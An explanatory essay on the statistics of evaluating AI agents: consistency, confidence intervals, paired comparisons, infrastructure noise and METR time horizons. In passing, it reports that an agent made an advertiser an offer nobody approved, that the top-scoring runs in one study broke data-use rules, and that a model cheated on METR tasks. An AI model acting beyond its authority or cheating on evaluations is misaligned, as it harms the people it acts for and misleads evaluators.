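Some researchers want to measure how repeatable an agent's results are without mixing in how good they are. Rabanser and colleagues do this with *outcome consistency*:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half of the runs succeed.

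Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. If the customer is entitled to the refund, p is 0.6 and the consistency is only 0.04. Customers in the same situation would get different answers, which is unfair and could expose the airline to legal claims.

But an agent that wrongly denied the refund every time would score 1 on outcome consistency, as would one that failed every task in every run. The score also drops when an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, because its results become less predictable. pass^k doesn't have this flaw, since a higher success rate on any task never lowers it. Outcome consistency is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

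The number of runs also affects the consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but it can't score 0 on five runs because they can't split evenly between successes and failures. Its score will average 0.2. Consistency scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. Outcome consistency was low for all 15, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Some of the difference may instead come from weaker models failing the same tasks every time, an explanation the researchers also offer for models that appeared more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions.

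### When varied attempts help

In response to the objection that consistency is not a virtue in itself, Rabanser and colleagues agree that its value depends on how the system is used. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, but an automated system that builds and releases software needs to produce the same result from the same input.

Even where only one result is acceptable, the attempts don't have to be alike. A coding agent may write its tests before the new feature in one run and after it in another, and both changes may be correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure such differences separately from the outcome. The differences matter to someone who has to audit the agent's work, but an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one of them is blocked.

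Variety among attempts is most useful when a correct solution is hard to find and easy to recognise. Codex, a 2021 model, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. For a smaller version of the model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100, because similar attempts tend to repeat the same mistake. A developer who tunes an agent for a high pass@k may therefore make its individual runs worse.

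The benefit of extra attempts depends on having a way to tell which one is right. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to choose a program, but only 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A user with a dependable check can keep retrying until an attempt passes it, but without one may not know which attempt to use.

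Extra attempts can also do harm. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work with simulated colleagues. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, made three scored attempts at each of 94 tasks. It solved 84% of them at least once and 50% every time. It had both successes and failures on 32 tasks, and on 16 of those it did something it was not supposed to do during a failed run. In one task, it made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. Unlike a failed program, which can be thrown away, an offer the advertiser has already received is not undone by a later successful run.

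## How much a score would change with other runs or other tasks

An agent that scores 65% on 100 tasks would probably get a slightly different score if it attempted the same tasks again, because chance decides some of its successes and failures. It would also score differently on 100 other tasks of the same kind, because some would be easier or harder for it.

The purpose of a score determines which of these uncertainties matters. A company that has tested an agent on the fixed list of recurring jobs it will do needs to know only how much the results vary between runs. Anyone who uses a benchmark to predict how an agent will do on other work also has to consider how much the score would change with different tasks.

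### The variance of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. Suppose an agent makes K runs at each of T tasks. Let B be the variance of its success rates between tasks, meaning the average squared distance of those rates from their mean. Let W be the variance between runs at the same task, averaged over all tasks. For a task that the agent solves with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p). Then:

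variance of the score = (B + W/K) / T

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty in the mean score that comes from W, the variance between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces that and also the uncertainty that comes from B, the variance between tasks. With pass-or-fail grades, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the mean score.

For a mean score of 0.65, B + W is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Suppose that B, the variance between tasks, is 0.1275 and W, the variance between runs of the same task, is 0.10. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the variance of the score is 0.2275 / 100 = 0.002275, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.0477. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is 9.3 points here. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. Five runs per task reduce the margin to 7.5 points, but more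 runs can't bring it below 7.0 because they don't reduce B.

If the tasks are fixed, B drops out and the variance is W/(TK). The margin then shows how far the score may be from the agent's long-run average on those tasks. With five runs, the margin is 2.8 points.

| Design | Total runs | Margin for tasks of this kind | Margin for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
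| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

A common mistake is to treat five runs at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent results. That gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, which is too narrow for predicting results on other tasks and too wide for predicting new runs of the same tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this error with 16 models that each attempted 99 recent programming problems five times. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

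In the study's data, repeating each problem an unlimited number of times would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation to average out. The problems were short and the models ran at a low temperature, so long agent runs may vary more.

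Repeating tasks is still worthwhile when new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the most precise design uses √(W/B × cost of a task / cost of a run) runs per task. In the example above, if writing and checking a task costs 25 times as much as a run, the best design uses 4.4 runs per task. An evaluator also needs at least two runs per task to estimate W.

### Margins measured on coding benchmarks

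Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks and report both margins for every model. The margins for other tasks range from 3.3 to 5.5 points, and the margins for rerunning the same tasks range from 0.4 to 1.9. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 67.3%, with a margin of 4.7 points for other tasks and 1.9 for reruns. The task margins are smaller than the 7.5 points in the example because partial credit produces fewer extreme grades than pass-or-fail grading.

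The smallest rerun margin, 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5.1, is probably too low. Its grades within a task had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.9 points. Over 500 runs, that implies a rerun margin of at least 1.96 × 16.9 / √500, or about 1.5 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated their margins from five overall scores, which can be close together by luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends calculating the variance within each task and then averaging. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimates from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimates from individual tasks.

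Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between reruns. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature on all 500 tasks ten times, a total of 60,000 runs. Across the ten rounds, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero.

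The median standard deviation between rounds was 1.5 points, close to the 1.4 points that the formula gives for 500 tasks if W is 0.10. From this figure, Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many rounds an evaluator needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

rounds per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 rounds per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. If a new agent scores 33% in one round and its predecessor scored 31%, that is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Even nine rounds would only establish which agent is better on the 500 tasks tested, and the order might be different on another 500.

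The models in that study are older, openly available ones, but newer models vary too. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. The ranking was more stable than the scores, and the same agents came first, second and last in every round.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE by 3.6 points. The two scores have task margins of 4.7 and 5.5 points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, an evaluator can use a *paired comparison*, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and calculating the margin from those differences. A task that is hard for both models lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin for the difference would be √(4.7² + 5.5²),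 or 7.2 points.

The benefit depends on how closely the two models' task scores are correlated. Here the correlation is 0.42, which gives:

margin = √(4.7² + 5.5² − 2 × 0.42 × 4.7 × 5.5) = 5.5 points

Vrdoljak and colleagues got nearly the same width by recalculating the difference on 2,000 random draws of 100 tasks from the benchmark, with repeats allowed. Their 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +9.7. They also randomly swapped the two models' results on each task to see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, and it did about 20% of the time.

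The comparison therefore doesn't show which model is better on tasks of this kind. It doesn't show that they are equally good either, since a lead of 9 points would also be consistent with the data. According to Miller's formula for planning such comparisons, an evaluator would need about 480 tasks, with five runs per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.6 points.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a real difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% with a margin of 3.7 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% with a margin of 4.3 points, so their intervals overlap. But the paired interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Because it excludes zero, it is good evidence that Fable is better on these tasks and others like them.

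Extra runs often help more when comparing two models on the same tasks than when estimating one model's score. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that random variation between runs usually added more uncertainty to the difference in scores than the choice of tasks did. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the variation between tasks cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On HumanEval's 164 problems, pairing and averaging over many runs reduced the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The top two models on ExpertCrowd-SWE are less alike. Their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, 8 in favour of Claude Opus 5.5 and 6 in favour of GPT-6 Astra, so another five runs would not show which is better overall.

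### Tasks from the same source

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but 20 bug reports from one project are likely to have more in common than 20 from different projects. If an agent struggles with the project's code, it may fail many of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance of the score by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated ρ at only about 0.04, using the published results of agents on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information on a typical agent's score as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

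A score varies much more from one set of tasks to another when the tasks within each set are variants of one another. Qiu tested a small model on sets of 100 arithmetic problems made from GSM-Symbolic's templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten versions each of ten templates.

Two repositories are too few to estimate how much an agent's results vary between repositories. When Qiu tried the standard remedy of resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the agent's score on the full benchmark only 53% of the time. Using a value of ρ from other agents' results raised this to about 95%. The problem doesn't arise for a company whose agent will work only on the two repositories tested. A company that wants to know how an agent will do across many projects should test it on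 a few tasks from each.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, also becomes unreliable when there are few tasks. An agent that solves 19 of 20 would get an interval from 85% to 105%, but no score can exceed 100%. If it solved all 20, the interval would have no width, as if it were certain that the agent never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small benchmarks to see how often such intervals contained the true success rate. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. For independent tasks with one pass-or-fail run each, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For T tasks, the Wilson interval includes every success rate p that is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/T) of the observed score.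 It uses the standard error that each possible rate would produce, instead of the one calculated from the observed score. For 19 successes in 20 tasks, it runs from 76% to 99%.

### Choosing the best of many configurations

A team that tries several prompts, harnesses and effort settings and reports the best score will usually overstate how good that configuration is. Suppose ten configurations each have a true success rate of 65% and run once on the 100 tasks from the first example. Luck between runs gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 70%. If the team ran that configuration again, its expected score would be 65%.

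Companies can do the same with models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few of them tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a case in which Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release. Similar versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the best of them gains less from luck than the best of 27 unrelated models would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, the correction for picking the best of 27 versions is the same as for picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

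Many published leads are too small to be convincing. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. In 391 of the pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even without correcting for selection.

A team that chose a configuration for its high score can remove the luck of the first runs by testing it again on the same tasks and reporting only the new result. If the team adjusted the prompt or harness after seeing the failures, it also needs to test on new tasks, to rule out overfitting to the old ones.

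It can take dozens of runs to tell which of two configurations is better at a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six combinations of harness and model. Results varied more among runs of the same combination than between the combinations' averages. With three runs of each, the worse combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

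Getting a good program was much easier than finding the best combination. Keeping the best of three programs reliably improved on a single attempt, measured on flights that were not used to make the choice. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected programs that broke the rules on which data they could use. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke these rules, and they included the seven highest scores. A team that picked the highest score without checking would probably have chosen one of them.

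When success rates are too close to tell apart, token use may be a better basis for choosing between setups. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates in different harnesses were at most 8 percentage points apart, equivalent to four tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

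### Memory limits and timeouts

More runs or more tasks average out luck but not differences between machines, because an agent whose machine has too little memory is short of memory in every run.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment in which the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the processor and memory allowance recommended for the task. With no cap, the model scored 6 points higher, and infrastructure errors caused 0.5% of tasks to fail, down from 5.8%.

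Most of the gain came from the extra memory letting the agent use methods that would not have worked otherwise, rather than from preventing crashes. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended allowance, errors fell to 2.1% but the score barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the calculation themselves, which takes far less memory.

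A generous limit and a tight one therefore test somewhat different abilities, and the right one for a buyer is whichever matches the machines they will use. The limit's effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Its staff have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this.

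Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat any change to the agent's time, memory or processors as a new version of the benchmark, so old scores don't apply to it and evaluators have to rerun the agents.

### Whether a run that hits a limit is a failure

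Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated 84 runs because the runs had reached the limit on steps or output tokens. Of these, 55 were from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 were from Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra had none, although its cap on output tokens was half that of Claude Opus 5.5.

The exclusions could account for the whole gap between the top two models. If Claude Opus 5.5 had received a zero for each of its 27 excluded runs instead of an average grade on a repeated run, it would have lost 27 × 67.3 / 500, or 3.6 points, and tied GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. The real effect was probably smaller, because agents are more likely to reach a limit on hard tasks, where the repeated runs would also have earned below-average grades. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash gives a loss of more than 4 points.

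One can reasonably argue for leaving such runs out, because the evaluator chose the limits and a user might be able to raise them. Terminal-Bench's maintainers noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its cap on output tokens, and suggested that a higher cap, which they had not enabled, might have helped. A score of zero on such a run may reflect the cap more than the model's ability.

For someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, a run that reaches a limit they would also impose should count as a failure, or receive whatever grade the unfinished work earns. The same applies if the agent uses up a realistic memory allowance. A user whose agent stops halfway has paid for the run and doesn't have the finished work. Repeating only the runs that hit a limit also gives an agent a second chance where it was doing badly, which models that finish or give up sooner don't get. Evaluators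 should repeat a run when the fault had nothing to do with the agent, such as a server outage. They need to set these rules before they see the results, and if they exclude any other runs, they should also publish the score with those runs counted as zero.

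## How success falls as tasks get longer

A benchmark score applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark, even if its margin of error is narrow. Many users want to give agents longer tasks, so they need to know how quickly success rates fall with task length.

### Multiplying the errors

In the simplest model, a task is a chain of steps, and a single wrong step ruins the run. An agent that gets each step right with probability s then completes a task of n steps with probability s^n. At 99% per step, it would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

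By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9%.

The formula is hard to apply to real agents because the number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and earned full credit in 23.4% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and earned full credit in 26.6%. From these figures, the formula gives an error rate per step of 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. This fivefold difference is misleading because the two models did about equally well on the same tasks, and GPT-6 Astra may do more in each step.

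Even with a fair way to count steps, the formula holds only if errors are independent, all steps are equally hard, and the agent can't recover from a mistake.

### Whether errors are independent

Errors are not independent if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average, but 100% on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. If each task has 100 steps, it would complete every task in the first half and 13% of those in the second, or 57% overall. The formula gives 37%, which is too low for the same reason that raising the average to a power underestimates pass^k.

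One error can also lead to another. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models the long but simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The models had all the information and instructions they needed, but their accuracy per step fell as the job went on. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. If an agent that doesn't reason first goes wrong early, starting a fresh run may work better than asking it to carry on.

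### Whether all steps are equally hard

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether the same steps are equally hard in a short task and a long one. Each task was a chain of calculations. At every step, the model had to multiply the previous result by a number from one list and add a number from another. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of 48 steps and a short version of each containing only the first 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times.

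In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The steps were the same, so the length of the task must have made them harder. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

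The second half of the 48-step task also went much worse than the first. If it had been as easy as the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would have been 49.5 percentage points higher. A formula that uses a single error rate measured on the short version would therefore overestimate success on the long one.

Zhao then looked for the cause by changing one part of the prompt at a time. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the length of the number lists while still asking for 24 results lowered the success rate by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 results lowered it by another 1.3 points, so most of the drop came from the extra material in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for only about half of the drop.

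These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, and a coding agent would write a program for such a task. But the result is a reason to give an agent only the files and instructions it needs for the current part of a job.

### Whether an agent can recover

The assumption that one wrong step ruins the run is the least realistic of the three. Programmers fix most of their mistakes before they finish, and an agent that runs its code can do the same. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of these errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

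An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and can still undo it. A crash or a failing test reveals a broken line of code, but a misread requirement may not show up in any test the agent runs. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the message back.

When the steps of a task are known in advance, voting can catch errors too. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They made a separate call to a language model for each move, giving it the current position and the method for choosing a move. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first to lead the others by a set number of votes.

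Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time, there is only one possible wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. The odds against the wrong answer winning are then 99^k to 1. The system would get through all the moves about 34% of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

The calculation assumes that errors in repeated answers to the same question are independent. If a model misunderstands a question in the same way every time, voting selects the wrong answer. Most software projects also can't be listed step by step beforehand, because a programmer often discovers the next step by doing the previous one. When a job can be split, for example into 200 similar file edits, having the agent make and check each edit separately is safer than asking for all of them in one run.

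### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids counting an agent's steps by measuring the length of a task in human working time. Its method page describes the procedure.

METR hires professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two hours and eight hours would average to four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

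Next, the agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the probability of success p from the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

The constant a is larger for more capable agents, and b controls how steeply success falls with task length. Each doubling of the task length t lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

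Suppose the curve gives an agent an 80% chance of success on a 70-minute task and a 50% chance on a 12-hour task. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by about 0.66. The predicted success rate is 70% for a three-hour task, 60% for a six-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. Because success declines gradually, the agent would still fail three in ten tasks at a quarter of its 50% horizon.

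### What a time horizon does not mean

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace 12 hours of an employee's work. METR's professionals came to each task without knowing the project, so a programmer who works on the code every day would often need less time. The horizon is closer to what a new colleague or a freelancer could do in 12 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and software can grade them. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

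A long list of small jobs doesn't count as a long task either. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A company that gives an agent a thousand small jobs should therefore look at the agent's success rate on small jobs.

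A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent's average success rate is predicted to be 50%. The agent may always solve some tasks of that length and never solve others.

### A constant failure rate

A time horizon gives the success rate at one or two lengths. Predicting it at other lengths requires a theory of how agents fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one. According to Zhao, Ord observed that METR's data fit a constant failure rate well, meaning that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of human working time. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps.

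An agent with a constant failure rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's other horizons can all be calculated from its 50% horizon, h. Its 80% horizon is h × log2(1/0.80), or 0.32h, and its 99% horizon is h × log2(1/0.99), or 0.0145h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

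Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, doesn't fit this pattern. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate of its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Reports put its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which is 0.10 of the 50% horizon rather than the 0.32 expected under this pattern. Even if the 50% horizon were at the low end of the interval, the ratio would be 0.22, although the 80% horizon is also an estimate.

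Other researchers found the same pattern more generally when they fitted curves that allow the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The best-fitting curves usually had a falling rate. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's chance of failing in any given minute falls as it gets further into a task. If so, an agent that had got through the first hours of a long task would be fairly unlikely to fail after that.

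Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the same curve can arise if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, but its average success rate falls quickly at first, as it fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the long tasks it still completes are easy. The 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and the 50% horizon 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15.

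Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly that curve. A mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise during the task can also produce it. The ratio of 0.10 therefore rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task.

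An agent's chance of success varies a great deal among tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if length alone determined that chance, all runs of a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happened in 83% of cases.

### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs are another way to test the theory. If the failure rate on a task is constant, completing it four times in a row is as hard as completing one task that is four times as long. The length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, even if failure rates differ between tasks. In a 2026 analysis of METR's data, cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

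This implies that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's second conclusion, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. That assumption didn't hold for Zhao's arithmetic chains, and it may not hold for real projects. METR's data show only whether each run succeeded, not whether agents deteriorate as they work or longer tasks are harder from the start.

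Splitting a long job and starting each part with a fresh context should help if agents deteriorate during a run, but if long jobs contain harder problems, splitting won't make those problems easier. A team can find out which is happening by recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and by giving the agent the first part of a job both on its own and as part of the whole job.

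If the factor of 2.4 held for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the agent would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about five hours. But the factor is an average over many models and may not fit any particular one.

### Horizons of current models

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. When METR (2026) remeasured 14 models with it, the new horizons were generally within the confidence intervals of the old ones. For models released after 2023, METR estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days, or growing about sevenfold a year.

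The new tasks soon became too easy for the models as well. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, METR called the expanded set nearly saturated. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

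In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved, so METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

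METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It uses a new set of tasks, some far longer than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

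A buyer should treat "a working week" as a rough estimate. The uncertainty intervals for earlier models were already very wide, and a single grading decision can move an estimate even further, as happened when deciding how to count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

Some critics think the figures are also a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimated 80% horizons with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies, and finds that the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam derived these estimates from the models' scores on a different index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest of the gap is less surprising because METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work.

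### Few long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) points out that about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none is over 30 hours long. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If most of the tasks at a certain length happen to suit a particular model, its horizon will be overestimated.

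*How to game the METR plot* shows how strongly a few tasks can affect the curve. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, yet it succeeded on about 60% of one- to two-hour tasks. The estimate was under an hour because the model failed every two- to four-hour task, which pulled the whole curve down. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit a success rate that stays level and then drops suddenly.

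Anyone with a particular kind of two-hour task would have learned more from the success rate on similar tasks than from the horizon.

### Uncertain human times

The human times are also uncertain, but METR's standard analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals became 14% wider.

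A consistent bias would affect the horizons more. If METR's professionals were all unusually fast or slow by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

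The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, the horizons are too short by that factor too, but their doubling time stays the same.

However, a bias that grows with the length of the task could change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

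### Equal ratios and unequal difficulty

METR also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 26 models and the 228 tasks, using a curve that could bend. They found that tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks of two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, much as METR assumes.

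Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks, withheld some families and predicted the results on them. The new curve's predictions were more accurate than the usual kind of curve's on all 12 measures they tried.

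Most of the improvement concerned older models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. Longer tasks matter more to a buyer in late 2026, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the 30 hours these data cover. A doubling of the horizon from 40 to 80 hours would mean little progress if agents found both lengths about equally hard, but a lot if the longer tasks were much harder.

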